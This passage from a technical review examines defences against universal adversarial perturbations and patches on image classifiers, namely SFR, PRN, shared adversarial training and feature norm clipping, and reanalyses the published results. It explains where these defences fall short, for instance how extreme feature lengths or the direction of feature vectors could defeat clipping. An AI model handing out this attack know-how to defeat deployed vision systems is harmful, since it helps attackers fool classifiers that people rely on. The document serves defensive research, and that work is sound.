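
With SFR the score is 0.982, and accuracy on attacked images is 76.1%. Solving for the clean accuracy gives

c = 2 × 0.79 × 0.982 − 0.761 = 0.79

SFR nearly triples accuracy on attacked images and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Borkar and colleagues do not list clean accuracy with SFR separately, but the same calculation for their other networks implies a loss of less than one point on CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet and about two points on VGG-16. These estimates are only accurate to within about a point, because the published scores are not exactly consistent with each other.

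The measure is also slightly lenient, because a defended network can score on images that the original network got wrong. Akhtar and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter version, using only images whose clean versions the undefended network labels correctly. On CaffeNet, the PRN's score fell from 93.6% to 88.7%. Borkar and colleagues use only the lenient version.

### Patterns computed for undefended networks

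The main tests use all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and five networks. For each network, Borkar and colleagues computed five test patterns with the original attack and a limit of 10 per pixel, using 10,000 images held out from the training set. Every pattern had to change the network's label for at least 80% of those images. They then tested each defended network on patterns made for that network and on patterns made for the other four. The table shows accuracy on attacked images. The last three columns show results for the pattern from another network that left the defended network with the lowest accuracy.

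| Network | Clean accuracy | Own pattern, no defence | Own pattern, SFR | Hardest borrowed pattern | Borrowed pattern, no defence | Borrowed pattern, SFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.564 | 0.109 | 0.542 | from VGG-16 | 0.431 | 0.457 |
| VGG-F | 0.584 | 0.150 | 0.550 | from VGG-16 | 0.417 | 0.492 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.686 | 0.260 | 0.653 | from VGG-16 | 0.472 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.684 | 0.240 | 0.655 | from CaffeNet | 0.549 | 0.615 |
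| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.270 | 0.761 | from VGG-16 | 0.626 | 0.763 |

All five networks recover at least 94% of their clean accuracy when attacked with patterns made for them. The test patterns differ from the 25 used in training, so the units must have learned to correct for more than those particular patterns.

Borkar and colleagues conclude from tests with patterns made for other networks that SFR also generalises to such attacks. That holds for ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet but hardly for CaffeNet. The VGG-16 pattern lowers an undefended CaffeNet's accuracy by 13.3 points, and SFR recovers only 2.6 of them. Against the pattern made for CaffeNet itself, SFR recovers 43.3 of the 45.5 points lost. The defended CaffeNet therefore does worse on a pattern made for another network than on its own, the reverse of the usual order. One would expect this if the units had specialised in the kind of pattern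 that the original algorithm produces for CaffeNet, the only kind used to train them.

### The Perturbation Rectifying Network and the other rivals

The PRN is the defence most comparable to SFR, because Akhtar and colleagues also designed it for universal perturbations and also leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Its first convolution turns the three colour channels into 64 feature maps, five residual blocks process these maps, and two more convolutions reduce them to 16 and then to three channels. The PRN is trained to restore the classifier's normal behaviour, so the target is the label that the classifier gives to the clean image, even if that label is wrong.

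The detector subtracts the PRN's cleaned image from the original, converts the difference to greyscale, and uses the discrete cosine transform to split it into coarse and fine patterns. A support vector machine, a simple two-class classifier, then uses the strengths of these patterns to classify the image as attacked or clean. The detector correctly classified 92.5% to 98.6% of images when the training and test perturbations had the same kind of size limit, and as few as 81% when they did not.

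Akhtar and colleagues report a success rate of up to 97.5% for the complete system. This rate is also a restoration score, and a defence that did nothing would have scored at least 50%.

For a limit of 10 per pixel, Borkar and colleagues give the PRN 0.936 on CaffeNet, 0.903 on VGG-F and 0.956 on GoogLeNet, or 0.952, 0.922 and 0.964 with the detector. SFR scores 0.976, 0.967 and 0.970. All six PRN figures exactly match those of Akhtar and colleagues, so Borkar and colleagues seem to have copied them. If so, they come from 10,000 test images and a different set of patterns. The PRN was also trained on only 40,000 images and 250 patterns, while SFR was trained on the full ImageNet training set and 2,000 patterns. SFR's small lead on GoogLeNet is therefore weak evidence about which design is better.

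The gap is wider on networks that Akhtar and colleagues never tested. On VGG-16 the PRN scores 0.690, barely above the 0.681 of the undefended network, while SFR scores 0.963. The comparison for ResNet-152 includes the most rivals:

| Defence | What it does | Restoration accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.670 |
| JPEG compression | compresses the image | 0.670 |
| Feature Distillation | compresses the image in a way adapted to neural networks | 0.676 |
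| High-level guided denoiser | cleans the image with a trained network | 0.739 |
| Adversarial training | retrains all weights on attacked images | 0.778 |
| Feature denoising | retrains all weights and averages similar feature vectors | 0.819 |
| PRN | cleans the image with a trained network | 0.834 |
| Pixel Deflection | moves random pixels, then smooths the image | 0.845 |
| SFR | repairs half the feature maps in up to six layers | 0.982 |

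Apart from the PRN and SFR, these defences target attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. The table also understates how well the two retrained networks resist attack. Xie and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 65.3% for feature denoising, so its score of 0.819 implies an accuracy of about 64% on attacked images. The attack therefore lowers its accuracy by only about one point, and its low score comes from the 14 points of clean accuracy it lost in training. Both networks' scores also barely change across the five attacks on ResNet-152 in the main tests, ranging from 0.813 to 0.819 for feature denoising and from 0.775 to 0.778 for adversarial training. SFR is still the better choice for a user who faces only old universal patterns, because it gives more correct answers, but the table does not show that it resists attack better than retraining does.

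### Different limits, stronger patterns and unfamiliar attacks

Borkar and colleagues trained the units only on patterns with a limit per pixel (an l-infinity limit), then tested them on patterns with a limit of 2,000 on total Euclidean length (an l2 limit). Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of an image, a length of 2,000 is a change of about 5 per value, but the attacker may concentrate the change and exceed 10 in places. Akhtar and colleagues report that patterns with a limit of 10 per pixel have lengths of about 2,400 for GoogLeNet and 2,850 for CaffeNet and VGG-F, so the l2 patterns are weaker overall.

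SFR scored 0.964 on CaffeNet, 0.961 on VGG-F, 0.926 on ResNet-152, 0.912 on GoogLeNet and 0.876 on VGG-16. The VGG-16 score corresponds to about 54% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 27% for the undefended network and 68% on clean images. The PRN scored higher than SFR on GoogLeNet (0.971) and lower on the other four networks.

They also raised the per-pixel limit for perturbations on CaffeNet from 10 to 25, at which they say people can see the perturbation. The regeneration units had been trained only on perturbations of strength 10.

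| Strength | No defence | PRN | Pixel Deflection | SFR | Accuracy on attacked images implied for SFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.976 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.543 | 0.603 | 0.616 | 0.952 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.896 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.854 | 0.40 |

The implied accuracies hold only if SFR keeps its clean accuracy of about 56%. At strength 25, SFR has lost about a quarter of the accuracy it had at strength 10, while the undefended network classifies only 2% of attacked images correctly. The PRN fails as soon as the pattern is stronger than it was in training, which makes this one of the clearest results in SFR's favour. Repairing feature maps evidently works better than cleaning the image when a familiar pattern is made stronger.

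The final test used six attacks that the units had not been trained on: NAG, GAP, sPGD, Fast Feature Fool, G-UAP and Singular Fool. Fast Feature Fool and G-UAP use no training images and search for a pattern that produces the largest possible values in the network's hidden layers. Singular Fool derives its pattern from singular vectors, the directions that a layer amplifies most. The best competing defence is Pixel Deflection for the three attacks on CaffeNet, feature denoising for GAP and G-UAP, and the guided denoiser for sPGD.

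| Attack | Network | No defence | Best rival | SFR | Implied accuracy on attacked images, without and with SFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | CaffeNet | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.941 | 0.16 → 0.50 |
| NAG | CaffeNet | 0.670 | 0.767 | 0.840 | 0.19 → 0.39 |
| Singular Fool | CaffeNet | 0.815 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.36 → 0.47 |
| GAP | ResNet-152 | 0.640 | 0.815 | 0.922 | 0.22 → 0.67 |
| G-UAP | ResNet-152 | 0.726 | 0.813 | 0.914 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
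| sPGD | ResNet-152 | 0.671 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.27 → 0.75 |

SFR leads in every row, which is better evidence of generalisation than the results on borrowed patterns. The PRN, which was trained on similar examples, scored 0.660 against NAG and 0.732 against Singular Fool, both lower than with no defence. SFR is weakest against NAG, where it recovers only about half of the lost accuracy. Its score of 0.840 there means that the network still mislabels about six in ten attacked images.

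### Attacks on the defended network itself

In all of these tests, the attacker computed the pattern without knowing about the regeneration units. Before the white-box attack on the defence, Borkar and colleagues trained the units further, in repeated rounds, on new patterns computed against the defended network.

On CaffeNet, the attacker used the original algorithm and aimed to change 85% of the labels. Without a defence, the algorithm reached this target in fewer than two passes through the images. It reached 87% against the PRN, but never exceeded 42% against SFR, even after 600 passes.

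This is a large difference, but the SFR units had trained on attacks against themselves, and Borkar and colleagues describe no such training for the PRN. The result shows that SFR with this training resists the original attack much better than a PRN without it, but leaves open how a PRN would perform after the same training. A fooling ratio of 42% is also still a serious weakness, since it means that a single fixed pattern changes more than two labels in five.

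Borkar and colleagues tested the defences on ResNet-152 with sPGD at strength 10. They had trained the regeneration units on sPGD patterns computed against both the original and the defended network. Accuracy under attack was 0.731 for SFR, 0.689 for the guided denoiser, 0.641 for feature denoising, 0.635 for adversarial training and 0.270 for the undefended network.

The figure for the guided denoiser suggests that this white-box attack was weak against at least one of the defences. In the earlier test with the original algorithm, the denoiser had a restoration accuracy of 0.739. Its clean accuracy must lie between about 0.74 and 0.79, given its other scores, so its accuracy on attacked images in that test was between 0.38 and 0.43. The attacker in that test knew nothing about the denoiser and had the same limit of 10 per pixel. An attacker with full knowledge could have reused the old pattern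 and done far more damage than the sPGD attack, which left the denoiser at 0.689.

SFR shows a similar warning sign. The version trained only on the original attack dropped to about 0.65 accuracy against G-UAP and 0.67 against GAP, both computed without knowledge of the units, while the further-trained version kept 0.731 against an sPGD attacker with full knowledge. The extra training may also have made the units resistant to G-UAP and GAP, but Borkar and colleagues do not report that test. They say they followed the attack settings of Mummadi and colleagues, who ran sPGD for only 20 steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. The 0.731 is therefore best read as accuracy under one short attack of the type used in training.

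### Shared adversarial training and an apparent tie

In the same comparison, Borkar and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.727 for Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training, which retrains all the weights and leaves the architecture unchanged. If both figures measured the same thing, adding units to a frozen network would work as well as relying on training alone. That would suggest that most of SFR's resistance to white-box attacks comes from training on attacks, and that the units mainly reduce the computation this training needs.

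Shared adversarial training addresses a mismatch between ordinary adversarial training and universal attacks. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every training image, but a universal attacker has to use one pattern for all images and can never do more damage than an attacker who can choose a new pattern for each. Ordinary adversarial training therefore prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary, which reduces its accuracy on clean images. Computing a true universal perturbation before every update would correct the mismatch exactly, but it takes far too long.

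The compromise is to share perturbations within small groups. The procedure for one batch of d images is as follows.

1. Split the batch into d/s groups of s images each.
2. For each group, compute a single perturbation that raises the average error on its s images, with a cap on the error of each image.
3. Add that perturbation to all s images of the group.
4. Update the network's weights on the attacked images.

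With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. Let ρ(s) be the average error when the attacker finds the best perturbation for each group of size s. Then

ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(d) ≥ ρ(universal)

Any perturbation that the attacker can use on a group of 2s images can also be used on each half of that group, so halving the group never weakens the attack. Larger groups bring the training objective closer to the universal attack without adding computation, because every image still contributes one gradient per step. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 189 seconds with or without sharing, compared with 3,118 seconds for the retraining method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

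Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness as the smallest perturbation size at which their attack makes the network mislabel 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, shared training raised robustness from 14.9 to 44.1, while clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 90%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, an undefended 50-layer wide ResNet had a clean accuracy of 77.57% and a robustness of 8.4. Shared training in groups of 32 changed these to 72.74% and 25.64. Ordinary adversarial training achieved most of that robustness gain without sharing, reaching 71.84% clean accuracy and 23.90 robustness at one of its settings.

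The 0.727 appears to come from the 72.74%. Borkar and colleagues write that they took the 0.727 from the published paper and that it applies to white-box attacks on the defence. But Mummadi and colleagues give 72.74% as the accuracy on unperturbed images, and they report no ImageNet accuracy for attacks of strength 10. They also use a different network, which classifies images into 200 classes rather than ResNet-152's 1,000.

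The near tie is therefore between SFR's accuracy under attack and another network's accuracy without any attack. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of robustness here. Another of Mummadi and colleagues' networks, trained in the same way but with clean images mixed in, had a clean accuracy of 72.77% but a robustness of only 12.70, about half that of the network with 72.74%. The 72.74% network's accuracy at strength 10 must be below its clean accuracy and, going by the robustness measure, above 25%, which leaves a very wide range.

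SFR may well outperform shared adversarial training, but the comparison does not establish this or separate the effect of the regeneration units from that of the training. Separating the two effects would require training the same ResNet-152 against the same attacks in two ways, once updating only the regeneration units and once updating the original weights with no units inserted. A third version, with the original weights frozen and units that had never been trained on attacks targeting them, would show how much protection the architecture gives by itself.

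### Attacks by way of another defended network

An attacker who knows that a developer uses SFR, but has no copy of the network, could build or download a different network with SFR, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. Borkar and colleagues used the original algorithm to compute patterns against defended versions of CaffeNet and ResNet-152, then tested them on three other defended networks. The table gives restoration accuracy.

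| Surrogate | VGG-F with SFR | GoogLeNet with SFR | VGG-16 with SFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet with SFR | 0.906 | 0.963 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-152 with SFR | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

They conclude that SFR stops attacks from transferring between networks. The scores are high, but some of these patterns do somewhat more harm than patterns from undefended surrogates. On VGG-F, the implied accuracy under the CaffeNet pattern is about 48% when the attacker takes the units into account and 56% otherwise. On GoogLeNet, the corresponding figures for the ResNet-152 pattern are about 59% and 64%. On VGG-16, the differences are small and go in both directions.

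Borkar and colleagues do not state how well the patterns fooled the surrogates. If the attack did poorly on them, as it did on the further-trained CaffeNet, the patterns were weak to begin with, and their failure on other networks is weak evidence about transfer. A stronger attack on the surrogates might produce patterns that transfer better.

### Missing tests and later work

The tests use only untargeted attacks, which are designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a label the attacker chooses. Untargeted attacks can have a similar effect to targeted ones, because Mummadi and colleagues found that an undefended network gives nearly all attacked images the same wrong label even when the attacker has not chosen one. But that label is whichever class the network is easiest to push towards. An attacker who wants another class needs a different pattern, and the regeneration units have not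 been trained on such patterns.

Borkar and colleagues also did not test universal patches, although they mention printed patches and stickers as a reason to take universal attacks seriously. A patch can change a pixel by up to 255, ten times the strongest perturbation they tried, and it replaces the image content beneath it. The regeneration units use at most a small neighbourhood of each location, so they may have nothing from which to reconstruct the covered part.

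The five networks are all convolutional and date from 2012 to 2015. SFR uses the weights of convolutional filters to select which feature maps to repair. Vision transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks in image recognition, make little use of such filters, so a defender would need another way to choose what to repair in them.

The choice of attack algorithms matters most for the white-box results. Borkar and colleagues used the original algorithm on one network and sPGD on another. They don't report restarting the attack from different random patterns, though restarts would help an attacker who gets stuck. Better optimisers have since appeared. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on three vision transformers and tested them on five convolutional networks. On average, sPGD patterns changed 30% to 41% of labels, depending on the transformer, and patterns from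 their own method changed 50% to 55%. Their method also had the highest average fooling ratio under every defence they tried.

Outside researchers have rarely tested SFR, although its code and trained models are public. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack that limits each frequency component of the pattern according to how visible it is to people. The paper reports that this attack is also stronger than the original attack against defended networks, including SFR. But one of the paper's two authors, Lina Karam, helped design SFR. The attack also does not limit the change to each pixel to a fixed maximum of 10, so it falls outside the conditions the units were built for.

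*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists SFR among the defences and says that, to its authors' knowledge, only adversarial training has withstood strong white-box attacks. This judgement covers defences in general and is not based on a new test of SFR. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) tested an image purifier and three kinds of robust training on ResNet-50, but not SFR. Adversarial training had the lowest fooling ratios, even though the attacker computed every pattern on an ordinary network. Sun and colleagues included SFR in their 2025 comparison, with much less favourable results.

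## Feature norm clipping: why patches produce long feature vectors, and the layer that shortens them

A universal patch covers only a small part of the image, but it has to determine the predicted label wherever the attacker places it and whatever else the image shows. Global average pooling makes this difficult. ResNet-50, the network in most of Yu and colleagues' analysis, turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a final 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors and averages all 49. A patch that covers 5% of the image is about 50 pixels wide and has the area of about two and a half grid locations. If every feature vector had the same length, the patch would contribute about a twentieth of the average, usually far too little to outweigh the rest of the image.

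An attacker can give the patch more influence over the output by making its feature vectors much longer than the others. Yu and colleagues found that successful patches do this. They placed LaVAN patches at random positions on ImageNet photographs and measured the length of the longest vector in the final grid, with and without the patch. The longest vector was much longer in the patched images, with a clear margin between the two groups.

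Other researchers have built defences on similar observations. *LanCe* (2019) attributes the success of patches to abnormally strong activations that overwhelm those from the rest of the image. *PatchGuard* (2020) argues that an attacker whose patch can affect only a few feature vectors must give them abnormally high values. *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini et al., 2022) uses over-activation inside the network to locate patches. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector that applies a range of thresholds to the first convolutional layer's activations and searches the results for clusters. Yu and colleagues go further by estimating how long a patch's vectors must be for the attack to succeed.

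### How far the influence of a pixel reaches

Their estimate depends on the patch's effect staying close to the patch, which a network's design does not guarantee. The theoretical receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the image that can affect it. Each 3 × 3 convolution widens this region by one pixel on every side, so a stack of n such layers covers a width of 2n + 1 pixels. Layers that reduce the grid's resolution widen it much faster. In a deep network, the theoretical receptive field can be larger than the image, so a patch in one corner could in principle affect every feature vector.

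Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most of this region has little influence on the output. They measured the influence of an input pixel xᵢⱼ on an output value y by the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢⱼ, the rate at which y changes with the pixel. The effective receptive field is the part of the region where this influence is not negligible.

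A one-dimensional network with ten layers, each of which adds pairs of neighbouring values, shows why the region is small. Every output depends on 11 inputs, and the influence of each input is the number of paths that lead from it to the output:

1, 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10, 1

The middle three inputs have 66% of the total influence, and the two outermost ones together have 0.2%. As the number of layers grows, these numbers approach a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers of filters with k equal weights on each side, its standard deviation is

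√( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

With 3 × 3 filters, 24 layers give a standard deviation of 4 pixels and a theoretical width of 49 pixels, while 96 layers give 8 and 193. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore makes the theoretical field about four times as wide, but only doubles the width of the region that most affects the feature.

The proof requires strong assumptions, including that every layer has the same filter weights. Luo and colleagues extend it to random weights and, with further assumptions, to networks that set negative values to zero. In their experiments with untrained networks, the effective field grew roughly as n to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. They also trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its theoretical field measured 505 × 505 pixels, but its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. A circle 150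 pixels across covers about 7% of the theoretical field.

The theory of the effective receptive field describes small changes to typical inputs. It applies less well to a patch, which is a large change that the attacker has optimised. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured the patch's effect directly. On ResNet-50, the average change in the final feature vectors decreased with distance from the centre of the patch, roughly following a Gaussian curve.

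### From a winning patch to a minimum length

Let cᵢⱼ be the feature vector of the clean image at location (i, j) of the final grid, and let dᵢⱼ be the change that the patch causes there. The attacked network then averages the vectors cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ. Yu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the ratio

R = max ‖dᵢⱼ‖ / mean ‖cᵢⱼ‖

which compares the largest change at any location with the average length of the clean vectors.

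Their derivation starts from the fact that, along a straight path from the clean image to the patched one, the total change in a feature value exactly equals the average gradient on that path multiplied by the difference between the two images. They then replace this average gradient with the effective receptive field, a bell curve centred on the feature's location. Because the images differ only inside the patch, only the part of the curve that overlaps the patch contributes. They also treat all filters alike, which lets them estimate the relative size of ‖dᵢⱼ‖ at every location from the curve and the patch.

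The next step is to compare class scores. Let y be the correct class, which the network chose for the clean image, and ŷ the attacker's target. For the attack to succeed, the target must have the higher score:

(1/hw) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ) · (w(ŷ) − w(y)) + b(ŷ) − b(y) > 0

Yu and colleagues ignore the offsets b, which are usually small. They also ignore cᵢⱼ · w(ŷ), the clean image's contribution to the target class, because it should be small compared with its contribution to the correct class. If w(ŷ) is no longer than w(y), the condition becomes

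Σᵢⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖ ( cos(dᵢⱼ, w(ŷ)) − cos(dᵢⱼ, w(y)) ) > Σᵢⱼ ‖cᵢⱼ‖ cos(cᵢⱼ, w(y))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. On the right, the largest possible cosine is 1, when the clean vector points exactly along the weights of the correct class. On the left, the best direction for the attacker is towards the target's weights and away from those of the correct class. If the two weight vectors are at right angles, this direction makes an angle of 45° with one and 135° with the other, and the difference between the cosines is √2. Inserting both ideal values gives

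√2 Σᵢⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖ > Σᵢⱼ ‖cᵢⱼ‖

The changes caused by the patch must therefore have a combined length of at least 71% of that of the clean vectors. This says nothing yet about any single vector. Let s be the share of the combined change that falls on the most affected location. Then

R > hw · s / √2

On a grid of 49 locations, an effect spread evenly has s = 1/49, and the limit is 0.71. If the whole effect fell on one location, s would be 1 and the limit would be about 35. The more concentrated the effect is, the longer the largest change has to be.

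For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured an effective receptive field with a radius of 71 pixels, which gave a limit of 2.2. That corresponds to an s of about 6.3%, or three times an even share. In their test with patches covering 5% of each image, R exceeded 2.2 for 99.2% of the images.

Despite this close agreement, 2.2 is an estimate and not a proven lower limit. Some of the simplifications raise it and others lower it, as the following table shows.

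| Simplification | When it fails, a real patch needs |
|---|---|
| The effective receptive field replaces the average gradient | more or less, depending on the image and patch |
| The two classes' offsets cancel or are negligible | more or less, usually by a small amount |
| The clean image adds nothing to the target's score | less, if the image already resembles the target |
| The target's weight vector is no longer than that of the correct class | less, if the target's is longer |
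| The two weight vectors are at right angles | more, if the angle is smaller |
| The patch changes the features in the ideal direction | more |
| The clean vectors point exactly along the weights of their class | less |

Yu and colleagues justify the assumption about the lengths of the weight vectors on the grounds that the attacker can choose any target. In their main ImageNet tests, however, the target is always "toaster", so the assumption cannot hold for every image unless "toaster" has the shortest weight vector of any class. They also acknowledge that real networks and patches generally do not reach the ideal cosines. The estimate depends only on the ratio between the two values, so errors in both can cancel, which may partly explain the good fit.

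R also measures the length of the change dᵢⱼ, whereas a clipping layer receives the sum cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ. If the clean vector cᵢⱼ has average length and dᵢⱼ is 2.2 times as long, the sum is between 1.2 and 3.2 times the average clean length, depending on the angle between them, and 2.4 times if they are at right angles. The derivation therefore predicts vectors up to a few times longer than average, not hundreds of times.

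### How the effect builds up with depth

If a defence acted only on the final grid, the patch's effect could build up through all the earlier layers. Yu and colleagues therefore measured R at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages. They used the average change at the patch's centre instead of the maximum because the earlier feature maps are less smooth.

| End of stage | Residual blocks passed so far | Average R |
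|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 3 | 1.05 |
| conv3 | 7 | 1.80 |
| conv4 | 13 | 2.98 |
| conv5 (final grid) | 16 | 3.39 |

A residual block is a group of convolutions with a skip connection around it. Between the end of conv2 and the final grid, R roughly triples over 13 blocks, an average increase of about 9% per block. The patch's dominance comes from many small gains rather than from any single block, and a defender can try to remove each gain before the next block adds to it.

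Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect concentrated effects in the earlier layers. They run a convolution backwards and ask what input would produce a given output. Suppose a one-dimensional filter computes

out[i] = in[i] − 0.5 · in[i − 1]

Solving for the input gives

in[i] = out[i] + 0.5 · out[i − 1] + 0.25 · out[i − 2] + …

An isolated peak of height 8 in the output therefore requires an input of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, which is still concentrated near the peak. For randomly chosen filters, they found that the inverse typically decays over about the width of the filter.

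This argument is weaker than the one for the final grid because it covers only a single filter with no non-linear step, and some common filters are exceptions. For example, the simple edge detector out[i] = in[i] − in[i − 1] produces an isolated peak wherever the input jumps from one constant level to another, even if the input stays high across the rest of the image. The measurements in the table are better evidence that patches have a strong local effect in the intermediate layers.

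### The clipping formula

A feature norm clipping layer compares each feature vector with the average length in the same feature grid. If fᵢⱼ is the vector that enters the layer and gᵢⱼ the one that leaves it, then

m = (1/hw) Σᵢⱼ ‖fᵢⱼ‖

gᵢⱼ = ( fᵢⱼ / ‖fᵢⱼ‖ ) · min( ‖fᵢⱼ‖, αm )

The layer shortens any vector longer than αm to that length and leaves the others unchanged. Clipping keeps a vector's direction, so the ratios between filter values at a location stay the same. The average m is computed from the image being classified, so the defender does not have to choose a separate limit for each layer.

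Yu and colleagues place a clipping layer after every residual block of ResNet-50, every inception module of Inception-V3 and every inverted residual block of MobileNet-V2, so the next module receives only clipped vectors. In a ResNet, the next block's skip connection also carries the clipped vectors, so the original long ones can't bypass the layer.

The parameter α sets how much longer than average a vector may be. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues recommend values between 1.0 and 1.1, which are strict enough to affect clean images too. Suppose an object fills half the grid with vectors of length 15, and the background fills the other half with vectors of length 5. The average is 10. With α = 1.1 the limit is 11, so the layer shortens every vector of the object and reduces its share of the combined length from 75% to 69%. Norm maps of ResNet-50's final grid show this flattening on both clean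 and attacked images. A larger α preserves more of the difference between object and background, but also leaves the patch's vectors longer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to FNC that offers smoother functions in place of the hard limit.

FNC adds no weights to train, but the defender has to update the network's batch normalisation statistics. During use, batch normalisation subtracts a stored average from each feature map and divides the result by a stored measure of spread. Both come from training, when the network had no clipping layers. Clipping shortens the feature vectors, which makes these statistics inaccurate, and the error would carry over into later layers. The defender therefore passes the training images through the clipped network again to update the statistics,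 without changing the weights. The code that jschenthu published as *FNS* does this in a separate step before the ImageNet attacks. For hard clipping, it sets α to 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

Yu and colleagues report that the layers increase ResNet-50's computation by about 5.0%. Unlike SFR, FNC is prepared without attacked images, so it cannot overfit to a particular set of patches. Its effectiveness depends on whether patches must produce unusually long feature vectors to fool the network.

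### What one clip does, and what several do

Suppose 48 of the 49 vectors in a grid have length 10, and the patch produces one of length 500. The lengths add up to 980, and the patch contributes 51% of that. The average length is 20, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 22. After clipping, the patch contributes 22 out of 502, or 4.4%.

These shares are only a rough measure of influence on the label, because the direction of each vector also matters. The example is also more extreme than the changes Yu and colleagues measured. In a more typical case, the patch's four vectors might have length 40 and the other 45 length 10. The average length is 12.4 and the limit is 13.7. Clipping reduces the patch's share from 26% to 11%, not far above the 8% of the grid it covers.

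The limit has a weakness, however. The patch's own vector is part of the average, so lengthening that vector also raises the limit. If its length is L and the other 48 vectors have length 10, the limit is

1.1 · (480 + L) / 49 = 10.8 + 0.022L

The limit rises by only 0.022 for each additional unit of length, but the formula sets no upper bound on L. With L = 5,000, the limit is 123 and the patch keeps about 20% of the combined length. With L = 50,000, the limit is 1,133 and the patch keeps about 70%.

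These figures are calculated, not measured in an attack. An attacker can change feature vectors only by changing pixels, so the pixel range and the network's fixed weights limit how long a patch can make them. But the figures show that a single clipping layer cannot guarantee that the patch's share stays small. A guarantee would also require showing how long the incoming vectors can be.

Repeating the clip changes the result considerably. The next table applies the same formula several times in a row, with nothing in between.

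| Length of the patch's vector | Share without clipping | After one clip | After two clips | After three clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 91% | 20% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 70% | 7.0% | 2.4% |

After each clip, the patch's vector raises the next average by much less. Its length approaches 11.02, slightly above the other vectors' length of 10, and its share approaches 2.2%.

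In a real network, a residual block sits between one clip and the next and can lengthen the patch's vector again. Every block would have to restore most of the lost length for the patch to keep its advantage. The average increase of 9% per block in the undefended ResNet-50 suggests that this would be difficult, although a patch optimised against the defended network might produce larger increases. Yu and colleagues compared R in ResNet-50 without clipping to R before and after each clip in the defended network. Clipping kept R lower throughout the network, and the difference from the undefended network grew with depth.

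### Turning a clipped vector

FNC has a gradient everywhere except where a vector's length exactly equals the limit, and a white-box attack on the defence can use it. For a clipped vector f, Yu and colleagues derive how its output g responds to small changes in f:

∂g/∂f = ( αm / ‖f‖ ) (I − P) + (α / hw) P

Here P = f fᵀ / ‖f‖² picks out the part of a change that lies along f, and I − P picks out the part perpendicular to f. The first term describes how the vector turns and the second how it lengthens.

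If one feature vector has length 25 and the other 48 have length 10, the average length is 10.3 and the limit is 11.3. If the attacker lengthens the long vector by 1 unit, the clipped vector grows by 1.1/49, or about 0.022. If the attacker pushes it sideways by 1 unit, the clipped vector moves sideways by 11.3/25, or about 0.45, which is 20 times as much. Clipping preserves direction, so the output turns by the same angle as the input.

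Yu and colleagues treat the lengthening term as approximately zero, which is accurate for small changes, particularly in the early layers. At the end of ResNet-50's conv2 stage, the grid has 56 × 56 locations and the factor is only 0.00035. On the final grid the factor is 0.022, so a very long vector can raise its own limit. In the example with L = 50,000, the lengthening term accounts for 1,122 of the limit of 1,133.

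Clipping also reduces the influence of the patch's pixels on the network, because the gradient of a clipped vector shrinks by the factor αm/‖f‖ or more, and further clipping layers can shrink it again. When Yu and colleagues mapped the effective receptive field for images with a patch in the centre, the patch's area was much darker with FNC than without it, which indicates less influence.

Small gradients alone do not make a network robust, because an attacker can still make large changes to the patch by using only the sign of each gradient value or by rescaling the gradients before each step. FNC stops the attacker from succeeding by making feature vectors long, so the attack has to rely on their direction and on the number of locations it affects.

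The inequality from the derivation gives an idea of how many locations the attacker would then need. Suppose that the patch fully controls k of the 49 final vectors, that each of these has length 11, and that the others have length 10. The patch's vectors point in the ideal direction, with a cosine difference of √2 between the target and the correct class, while the clean vectors point exactly along the weights of the correct class. The patch wins if

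11 · √2 · k > 10 · (49 − k)

which requires at least 20 locations, or 41% of the grid. This is far more than the area of a 5% patch, though the patch also has weaker effects on the surrounding locations.

Most images give their correct class much less support than this. If each clean vector favours the correct class by a cosine difference of only 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 3 · (49 − k), and 8 locations are enough. FNC should therefore work best on images with a clear object and worst on those with weak evidence for the correct class. One of Yu and colleagues' failures fits this pattern. The clipped patch still determined the label of a photograph of chocolate sauce, probably because the sauce has little texture and produced only short feature vectors.

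### Why a dense perturbation can pass

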